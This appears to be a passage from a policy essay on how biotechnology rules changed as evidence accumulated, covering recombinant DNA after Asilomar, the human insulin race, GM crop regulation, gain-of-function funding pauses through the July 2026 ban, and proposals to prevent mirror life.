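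The longest delay came from keeping rules in place after the evidence no longer supported them. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts concluded that the E. coli strain K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH issued relaxed guidelines 18 months later, in December 1978. The intervening steps included further scientific meetings, a 136-page proposal mailed to more than 2,500 people, a 60-day comment period and a public hearing.

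The new guidelines lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some entirely. They also included a procedure for amendments, which NIH then made about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) reports that about 80 percent of studies used *E. coli* K-12 as the host. NIH eased the rules for many of these studies in January 1980 and exempted research with K-12 in July 1981, four years after the Falmouth meeting.

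The rules were relaxed partly because, as Talbot wrote in 1983, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. A clean record under strict containment could mean that the danger was small or that the containment worked, so the direct studies of K-12 were better evidence. Scientists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot process, and this made it less likely that a stray animal gene would function in a bacterium. Yi adds that political support for deregulation and for private ownership of genetic inventions grew in the same years and contributed to the relaxation.

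### The race to make human insulin

Diabetics in the 1970s relied on insulin from cattle and pigs. Three groups wanted to use bacteria to make human insulin instead. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard. William Rutter and Howard Goodman formed the second by combining their laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third was Genentech, the company Boyer founded in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson.

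The university groups copied natural genes. They took messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions, from pancreatic tissue and used an enzyme to convert it back into DNA. Genentech instead paid the chemist Keiichi Itakura and his colleague Arthur Riggs, at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, to assemble genes from chemicals.

The guidelines required P4 containment for copying natural human genes, but they did not cover synthetic genes. Hardly any laboratory outside the military could provide P4 containment. The distinction had a safety rationale, because natural animal DNA might contain a hidden virus, while chemists who build a gene know what is in it. But it did not address any danger from the hormone itself, which a bacterium would produce from either kind of gene.

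#### A breach at UCSF

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, began copying the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. NIH's committee had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it, and Ullrich apparently did not know he needed both approval and certification. The group eventually destroyed the clones and reported success with another plasmid, soon after NIH certified that one in the spring. If that account is correct, the certification rule delayed them by about three months.

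Historical accounts disagree about how well the group behaved. Stern writes that the work stopped when Rutter learned of the breach. In Yi's account, the researchers discovered the breach on 4 February and continued to study the clones until early March. Yi also reports that they finished the published experiment only three weeks after certification, which later led to suspicion that they had not performed it as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

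The race models predict this kind of corner-cutting, but the danger here was slight because NIH had already approved the plasmid and the missing step was largely administrative.

#### A month at Porton Down

Gilbert's group got bacteria to make rat insulin in 1978 and was ready to try the human gene. No suitable laboratory was available at home, so four of the researchers went to Porton Down, the British military research centre, with P4 facilities. Gilbert recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* flying over with essentially a laboratory in a kit. The researchers changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks ready in case an alarm meant the whole laboratory had to be sterilised.

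They had a month, and they failed because their genetic material had become contaminated during preparations for the journey. They discovered this only after doing much of the work, when they had no time to start again. Ullrich had similar bad luck when he took his own materials to France, where the drug company Eli Lilly had a laboratory and the containment rules were slightly looser.

Genentech's researchers could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. They had practised on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, and got bacteria to make it by August 1977. Insulin was harder because it has two chains, which the team had to produce separately, purify and join. They succeeded on 24 August 1978. Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech and began selling the insulin in 1983.

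#### Did the rules decide the race?

The rules certainly influenced Genentech's choice of method. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and Riggs later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi concludes that without Asilomar the race might have ended differently. NIH relaxed its guidelines only four months after Genentech won.

Stern puts more weight on Genentech's focus on a single commercial goal, while the university scientists also had students to train and broader questions to answer. In his view, Ullrich would have finished after Genentech even if the French experiments had worked. Gilbert's group might have finished at about the same time, but it would have been much further from a saleable product. Itakura had also cut the time needed to synthesise a gene from years to weeks, which made Genentech's method attractive regardless of the rules.

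The rules therefore probably deprived Harvard of its chance of a tie. The contamination was an accident, but without the P4 requirement the group would not have gone to England and could have tried again in its own laboratory. Patients may have lost little time, since the method that fell outside the rules was also the one that led most directly to a drug. The larger loss was to science, because copying from natural messenger RNA can reveal how cells regulate their genes, whereas a synthetic gene reproduces a sequence that its makers have chosen. Biologists who wanted to study human genes by copying them had to find a P4 laboratory or wait until NIH relaxed the rules.

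### Crops, where the rules tightened

Genetically modified (GM) crops have had a different history. Companies began growing them commercially in Argentina, Canada and the United States between 1995 and 1997, and many other countries have since made their rules stricter. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth argue in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important* (2025) that this reverses the main lesson of Asilomar, which was to adjust the rules as evidence accumulates.

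Ludlow and colleagues chiefly criticise the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governs the movement of living modified organisms between countries. It took effect in 2003 and now has 173 parties. The protocol lets governments consider social and economic matters, such as consumer choice, ethics and farm labour, when they decide whether to admit a crop. Ludlow and colleagues say nobody has the methods or data to assess many of these. They consider such caution out of proportion to the risk, because governments had made 4,485 risk assessments of GM crops by the end of 2019, and every credible one found the crops no riskier than conventional varieties. People may dispute which assessments are credible, but the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2016 after reviewing more than 900 publications.

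The evidence that the Protocol itself keeps GM crops out is weaker. In a comparison of 55 countries, 19 of the 49 parties had adopted GM crops by 2019, compared with five of the six countries outside the agreement. Ludlow and colleagues say this does not prove causation. The six include the United States, Argentina and Canada, which were growing GM crops years before the Protocol existed, and their success with the crops may have kept them out of the agreement.

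Delays are easier to document than their causes:

- The European Union (EU) held up imports of GM products from 1999 to 2003, and the World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delay was illegal.
- Kenya banned GM crops for ten years, until 2022.
- Developers of GM animals have waited about ten years beyond the ten that an evaluation normally takes.

The money lost is less certain. Ludlow and colleagues warn that estimates of the cost of getting a crop approved have many measurement problems, and they rely more on estimates of the cost of delay. One study of Australia's moratoriums on GM canola estimated that they caused a loss of A$485 million and the use of an additional 6.5 million kilograms of pesticide ingredients. Such figures depend on assumptions about how many farmers would have planted the crop and how well it would have done.

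Defenders of precaution reason that a harm may exist before anyone has evidence of it. The precautionary principle, which the EU adopted into law in 1992, allows governments to act against a serious threat without waiting for proof. *Responsible Learning About Risks Arising from Emerging Biotechnologies* (Bouchaut and Asveld, 2021) reports the arguments on both sides. Supporters say the principle confines risks, makes good use of existing knowledge of them, and can help the public accept biotechnology. Critics find it confusing and say it deprives Europe of the technology's benefits.

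Defenders of the rules have a stronger case for crops than for laboratory bacteria. The strain χ1776 was safe because it would die outdoors, but a crop has to thrive there, so farmers cannot use the biological containment that the Asilomar scientists relied on. The Asilomar statement also warned that large-scale use in agriculture might cause serious problems in the longer term. This justifies testing a new kind of plant carefully, but it is a weaker reason to demand the same proof again for a familiar one.

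Bouchaut and Asveld, who interviewed nine people involved in Dutch biosafety, complain instead that the rules give researchers little reason to investigate new risks. When an experiment contains something new, regulators can forbid it, demand a more secure laboratory or ask the researchers to change it until it fits the existing categories. A precautionary system can therefore limit the knowledge regulators would need to relax the rules. Sometimes they still learn enough to do so. In 2015 the Netherlands let institutions assess their own lower-risk laboratory work because regulators had seen so many similar applications, and researchers said this saved them time.

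Gene editing has raised the question again, because it can change an organism's DNA without adding any from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that organisms edited with CRISPR, the most widely used technique, counted as genetically modified under the law at the time. Developers therefore faced the full approval process even for small edits. Argentina created a separate route for gene-edited products, which made approval faster and cheaper.

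### What Asilomar left out

The fiftieth anniversary of the conference, in 2025, prompted historians and policy researchers to re-examine its narrow agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technology. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. Yi argues that the organisers reduced the debate to questions of technical risk, which scientists could settle among themselves.

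NIH later corrected part of this. Its advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. By the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. In 1982 the committee returned to the military question and considered prohibiting the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided that the 1972 convention already covered this.

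Of the omissions, commerce mattered most for the insulin race. In November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Berg knew of this before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Cohen later defended the patent partly as a safety measure, because Stanford could make following the NIH guidelines a condition of a company's licence. Yi finds little evidence that anyone controlled the technology effectively in the races that followed.

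The guidelines never bound companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, many to extend federal control, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Johnson reports that most companies chose to comply anyway. Ludlow and colleagues doubt that the same arrangement would work as well now. Many governments pay for a smaller share of research than they did in 1975, and since 1980 American universities have been able to own and sell what their scientists invent with public money. Grant conditions therefore apply to fewer laboratories, and the laboratories they cover have more to gain from being first.

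## Gain-of-function research: from the 2012 pause to the 2026 funding ban

The rules on experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous have become stricter, whereas the rules on recombinant DNA loosened as evidence accumulated that the engineered bacteria were harmless. Influenza researchers halted some of their own work in 2012, and by July 2026 the US government had banned federal funding for a broad class of experiments. Evidence has played a smaller part in this dispute because supporters hope the research will prevent a rare disaster, critics fear it will cause one, and neither side can point to many cases.

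"Gain of function" could describe much of ordinary biology, including the bacteria that Genentech altered to make insulin. The disputed research makes a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale thinks perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do this research, a handful of them in the United States.

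### The bird flu experiments of 2011

The controversy began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the two groups responsible. H5N1 sometimes infects people but does not spread easily among them.

Supporters of this research expected to learn how a virus might evolve, which would help them design vaccines and other countermeasures before an outbreak. Anthony Fauci, who then ran NIH's infectious disease institute, argued in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks. He wrote that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it.

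Even if nature is far more likely than the experiments to cause a pandemic, the experiments make people safer only if they reduce the natural danger by more than they add. Suppose, for illustration, that nature has a 2 percent chance of producing an influenza pandemic each year and that the experiments add 0.02 percentage points. The natural danger is then a hundred times greater, but the experiments would still have to reduce it by more than 1 percent. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of the research, complains in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments. NIH commissioned a large study only after the controversy began, and that study dealt mainly with the risks.

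The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, called for more oversight because he feared that the research could itself lead to a pandemic if a virus escaped through an ordinary lapse in laboratory safety. Critics also worried that a published result could help someone build a weapon, a risk that better containment would not reduce.

### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

H5N1 researchers stopped their work in 2012 to allow time for discussion, and resumed in January 2013. As in 1974, the halt was voluntary, and the researchers who agreed to it were the ones who would lose time. Because so few laboratories were involved, they could tell fairly easily whether anyone was breaking it. Fauci acknowledged that the discussion might delay or even prevent some important experiments. In February 2013, the US government published new policies for research with certain pathogens and toxins.

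The government imposed the second pause in 2014, when the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Federal officials lifted the moratorium in December 2017, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*. A project that stopped for the whole moratorium therefore lost about three years, compared with the 23 months between the Berg letter and NIH's first recombinant DNA guidelines.

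The pause covered only federal funding, and critics say NIH applied it inconsistently. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) reports that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Whether that work met the government's definition of gain-of-function research is disputed.

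### Case-by-case review

From December 2017, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, was supposed to weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before NIH funded them. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms-control group's scientific panel, thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a more rigorous review.

According to Britschgi, the panel examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The funding agency decided which proposals to send to the panel, so it could avoid a review by classifying an experiment as something else. The number of reviews could also be small because few American laboratories do such work.

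The Biden administration tried to clarify the definitions in a new policy in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but disliked how little the public would learn about the research under review. Researchers who worried about excessive restrictions were also largely optimistic. In an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters called the policy the clearest set of rules in the world but wanted Congress to extend it to research without federal funding.

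The policy would also have increased paperwork, because it greatly enlarged the list of organisms, toxins and experiments that needed review. COGR, an association of research institutions, expected the new burdens to be substantial. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May, so the preparations for it did not improve safety. Biosafety officers and scientists had spent hundreds of hours on them, according to Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction*.

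### The order of May 2025 and the tuberculosis projects

Trump's order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). It also told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. NIH stopped accepting applications for such research on 7 May (*Implementation Update*, 2025). On 18 June it announced that it would terminate or suspend existing projects.

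NIH had suspended about 40 projects by late July. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It also reported that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Most of the tuberculosis projects investigated how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some sought ways to weaken it. NIH had flagged twelve because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment. In a letter described in the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, 40 organisations objected that NIH had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had been doing safely for more than 40 years.

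Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers considered safe. NIH defended this in a statement that OncoDaily republished as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said its staff had been asked to identify every project that might fall under the definition, but had shortened the list by judging for themselves which ones did. Pausing every doubtful project is defensible if a second review follows quickly. Here it did not, because the White House missed its deadline of 2 September 2025 by more than ten months.

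Critics of gain-of-function research were unhappy with the list too. It included almost no virology, but it did include bacterial and fungal projects that posed little risk to the public. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has campaigned against the research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report their projects. He believed that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and were continuing. If he was right, the suspension stopped a good deal of tuberculosis research but left most of the pandemic risk in place.

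### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bears the date 20 July, though NIH did not announce it until the 28th. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful (a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms);
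2. disrupting immunity to the agent or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making the agent resist useful treatments or preventive measures, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. The ban can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists of organisms. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern.

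Agencies may still fund research that could produce one of the seven outcomes, but only after a review. The lead scientist must first declare in writing whether the proposal falls into this category. If it does, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps assess its risks and benefits. A single independent, government-wide body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security.

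The scientist must also submit a risk-reduction plan showing how the project will avoid the prohibited research. A plan for doing that research safely is not acceptable, however good the laboratory. In this respect the policy is closer to Joy's relinquishment than to the 1976 NIH guidelines, which allowed most risky experiments under strict enough containment. But according to one footnote, reviewers should weigh the potential benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures.

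The review body's independence is uncertain. The funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and the agencies make the final decision. Biosafety advocates had wanted a body outside the department that pays for the research, though creating one would require an act of Congress.

#### Penalties and missing guidance

A scientist whose project may have crossed into the prohibited category must stop work immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose current grants immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Their employers can face the same penalties, even for failing to recognise and report an unexpected result. Lawyers writing for Mondaq (2026) say a false declaration could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government.

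Privately funded laboratories face no direct ban. The government strongly encourages them to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal funding later.

Much depends on the line between a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome and the potential for one, which the policy defines as a likelihood that experts consider non-trivial. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's guidance had apparently not appeared by 24 November. On that date *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for it, although the list included NIH's new guidance on synthesis screening.

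The delay prolongs the suspensions because, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. Even if both had been ready on 17 November, a 90-day review would have lasted until mid-February 2027. A project suspended in July 2025, under a measure NIH had described as temporary, would by then have been idle for 19 months.

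### The warning of a chilling effect

In the *Science* article *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reported concern even among people who want tighter regulation. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, thought agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins who had given the 2024 policy qualified approval, believed the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases.

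Wain-Hobson (2026) doubts this motive and asks why NIH would want to discourage research that it exists to fund. He also points out that most of the seven categories appeared in a 2004 American report on dual-use biology, so microbiologists had two decades to prepare. But that report recommended reviewing such experiments, while the new policy bans some of them.

The funding ban could have a chilling effect even if nobody intended one. A scientist who wrongly declares a project harmless may lose five years of funding, while one who chooses another subject faces no penalty. The review body may also check up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. Cautious scientists could therefore avoid even permitted research, and universities have reason to encourage this. So far this is a prediction. A fall in applications for permitted work on pathogens, compared with other areas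 of biology, would be evidence for it, but four months without guidance is too short a time to show one.

### What the forgone research was worth

The best-documented loss is in tuberculosis research. The suspended projects had passed scientific and safety reviews, and the disease kills about 1.3 million people a year. To illustrate the effect of a short delay, if a treatment would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, delaying it by one month would lead to about 1,100 more deaths. But the projects were mostly basic research, few such projects lead to a treatment, and nobody has estimated the chance that these would.

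The value of the influenza experiments is harder to establish. Wain-Hobson argues that virologists have never predicted a pandemic and that the next one after the 2011 experiments came from a coronavirus, not H5N1. This is a fair objection to promises of prediction, but a study of bird flu could still be useful without predicting a coronavirus. A better test would be whether a vaccine, or a decision about which viruses to monitor, depended on the results. The American Society for Microbiology's reply to the 2026 policy, reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, was a more general warning that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. One of the society's officers proposed spending on safer facilities and training instead.

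### Whether the pauses reduced the risk

The 2026 policy rests on the claim that, for some research, the benefits do not justify the risks under any circumstances. Ebright told Britschgi that an accident could kill tens of millions of people. If an accident would kill 10 million and a laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Very little research could justify that. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, and a modest contribution to a vaccine would outweigh it. The case for a total ban therefore depends on a probability that neither side can measure well.

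History shows only that the danger is real. Wain-Hobson cites the 1977 influenza pandemic, which may have come from a vaccine that its makers had not weakened enough. If so, the accident happened in vaccine development, which the 2026 policy expressly leaves legal. He also suspects that COVID-19 came from a laboratory but concedes that the scientific question remains open.

No pandemic can be traced to the period of either pause, but this is weak evidence that the pauses helped, since the same is true of most three-year periods without a pause. A pause in one country also leaves laboratories elsewhere free to continue. If four of a dozen equally risky laboratories were American, stopping them for three years would remove 12 of 36 laboratory-years of risk. The other eight would keep working, and might take on work that the Americans had given up.

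A pause also only postpones a transition risk, such as the danger of performing a particular experiment, unless the laboratory's precautions improve in the meantime. The 2017 panel changed hardly any of the experiments it reviewed, which suggests that the long funding pause did little to improve precautions. The danger that someone will misuse a published method is a state risk, so delaying publication by three years removes three years of that danger, even if the experiment eventually goes ahead.

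## Mirror life: a capability given up before it existed

The July 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those of all known life. The bird flu researchers paused after they had their results, but some of the scientists best equipped to build a mirror bacterium gave up the idea in 2024, when they were probably at least ten years from succeeding.

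### Why handedness matters to an infection

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. The two forms contain the same atoms in the same order, but one cannot take the other's place. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Enzymes and receptors recognise other molecules largely by shape, so they often fail to act on the mirror form. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but cannot digest it.

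A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. A laboratory might be able to produce one, but evolution could not, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe what would probably happen if one escaped. Phages, the viruses that kill more bacteria than anything else, could not infect it, because its cellular machinery could not read their genes. Amoebae and other microscopic grazers might swallow it but could not digest it.

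The immune system would probably fail at several stages. Its first defences detect bacteria with receptors that bind to particular chiral molecules, and these receptors would mostly miss the mirror versions. The body usually needs a signal from those defences before it makes antibodies. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first because antibodies can bind to almost any shape, as Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). To make antibodies, the body usually also has to cut up the bacterium's proteins and display the pieces, and mirror proteins resist cutting. Cooper and Sweere compare these failures with two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune response. Patients have severe infections from early life, and at least 40 percent die despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium might therefore kill just by multiplying,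 even if it made no toxin.

A few antibiotics, including the fluoroquinolones, should still work against mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection, and nobody could treat all the world's soil and oceans.

A mirror bacterium's main difficulty would be finding food, since most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Some scarcer nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their own mirror images, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on these alone. Suppose, to invent an example, that for every 100 ordinary bacteria in a pond, 100 more are produced each day and 100 are lost, mostly to phages and grazers. For every 100 mirror bacteria, only 30 might be produced, because they have less food, but only 20 lost. Their numbers would then grow by 10 percent a day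 and double in about a week. If only 15 were produced, they would die out.

### From a research goal to a warning

Mirror life's isolation from other organisms once looked like a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. Chemists at Purdue University had warned in 1992 that normal life could not attack an escaped mirror organism, but biologists thought the prospect too remote to take seriously.

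In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. They hoped to learn how to design cells and to use the bacteria to make new drugs. Later that year, a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota won grants of about $4 million for the work, as Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism*. Chinese and German agencies also funded research in mirror biology. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who was at the Virginia meeting, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended.

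Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 he took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman could not find a mistake, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. A larger group, including Adamala, then spent months trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity. She told Zadeh that her change of mind was "very gradual".

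In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that, although most of them had started out sceptical, they now believed that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in many plant and animal species, and that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Several of them were giving up their own long-term goal, which makes their judgement more persuasive than a warning from people who had no such goal to give up.

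They also rejected the compromise that let recombinant DNA research go ahead in the 1970s, which was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. This would make an accident less likely, but anyone who obtained the bacterium could remove the dependence fairly easily, and others could copy the method and omit the safeguard.

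### Doubts about the danger

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects a mirror organism to do badly because it could not eat what its neighbours eat and would face fierce competition from them. In the pond example, he expects the lower birth rate to decide the outcome. He thinks supporters of a moratorium have not taken this argument seriously enough.

*Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), an account of two symposia in Japan, reports a more detailed version of this argument from Chikara Furusawa, who studies bacterial evolution. Bacteria often acquire new abilities by taking genes from other species, but a mirror bacterium could not use natural genes. If it escaped without the ability to make an essential compound such as the vitamin biotin, it would probably die out before it evolved that ability. Furusawa therefore rates the global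 threat as relatively low. His reasoning is reassuring about a stripped-down first mirror cell, but less so about a mirror *E. coli*, which could make what it needs from simple nutrients. Cooper and Sweere add that researchers have already bred ordinary *E. coli* to feed on mirror amino acids.

The immunological argument also has a gap. Glycans, the complex carbohydrates on the surface of cells, occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than the isolated mirror proteins scientists have tested.

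The evidence is strongest on phages and weakest on worldwide spread, which scientists can only infer from how single molecules and ordinary invasive species behave. Testing that prediction directly would require building the organism. But the mismatch between mirror and ordinary molecules works both ways, so an ordinary bacterium given only mirror nutrients should fare much as a mirror bacterium would in the wild. Cooper and Sweere recommend such experiments, which could safely resolve part of the disagreement with Ellington.

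Alexander Titus, a member of a US national commission on biotechnology, raised a separate objection, telling Zadeh that the scenario distracts from real, measurable biological threats. His objection supports limiting the money spent on the problem, but it doesn't justify building a mirror bacterium.

### Meetings, funding rules and RAND's strategy

The scientists who wrote the *Science* paper and their allies set up a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries endorsed a call to prevent the creation of mirror life. More than a hundred scientists met in Paris that summer, according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, and conferences followed in Manchester in September 2025 and in Singapore a year later. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.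 In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers proposed a global forum to develop rules.

*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, points out that no binding international ban exists. The American rule of July 2026 applies only to federal funding.

That same month, the research organisation RAND published a plan for going further, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot rely on correcting problems as they appear, because there would be few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism, and once it existed, containment might already be impossible. Knowledge of how to make it could also spread quickly. In the terms used for other technologies, the first success would create a state risk that nobody could later remove.

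Kalra and colleagues want the United States to engage the other scientific powers first, especially China. The materials and skills are available worldwide, so an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was supposed to prevent. They also recommend that the United States commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. In most race models, a government that suspects a rival has a reason to speed up. With mirror life, it would gain nothing by matching the rival, because it could not protect its own people or crops from the result. This argument fails if some government believes it could control mirror bacteria as a weapon, a possibility that Kalra and colleagues take seriously. A companion paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), urges governments to explain the danger to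 researchers, businesses and the public, and to anticipate their objections.

#### Ten to thirty years

Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by RAND in November 2026, puts mirror life ten to thirty years away. Signatories of the *Science* article had given the same range, so its estimate may not be independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites an estimate that success within a decade would take resources comparable to those of the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. The American grants of 2019 came to about a thousandth of that sum. At one of the Japanese symposia, a leading researcher on synthetic cells thought that even 100 years might not be enough.

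Progress on building ordinary cells could make mirror cells possible sooner. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, an assembly of non-living components that can copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Biologists do not consider it alive, and its molecules have the normal handedness. But a method for starting up a cell from synthetic parts should also work with mirror parts, if someone can make them.

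### Where the line should fall

Hardly anybody wants to ban mirror molecules. They cannot reproduce, and they make good drugs because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. Etelcalcetide, a medicine for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on this research or on most work with ordinary synthetic cells, but they would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.

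The hardest case, the mirror ribosome, lies between the two. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins far more easily than chemists can. Adamala considers it a natural place to stop, because the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that the estimate of ten to thirty years would no longer hold once somebody had built a mirror ribosome.

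Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that the ribosome would probably make drug discovery much faster and that a halt now would be premature. He wrote that his group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and that the ribosome is still years away. It would produce only small proteins, of perhaps 300 amino acids, whereas a living cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components, many of which nobody has yet characterised.

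Zhu accepts that scientists should not create dangerous organisms of either handedness. He would update the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when scientists first assemble a self-replicating cell of normal handedness from biological parts. He expects governments to have time to act after that, because a mirror version would be much harder to make.

His proposal is the opposite of RAND's, and it depends on the checkpoint being easy to recognise. SpudCell suggests it may not be. Scientists could argue for years over whether something that divides for a few generations counts as self-replicating, and treaties and laws also take years to prepare. But stopping at the ribosome would impose a much higher safety tax than stopping at the genome, because researchers would give up a tool that has a medical use of its own.

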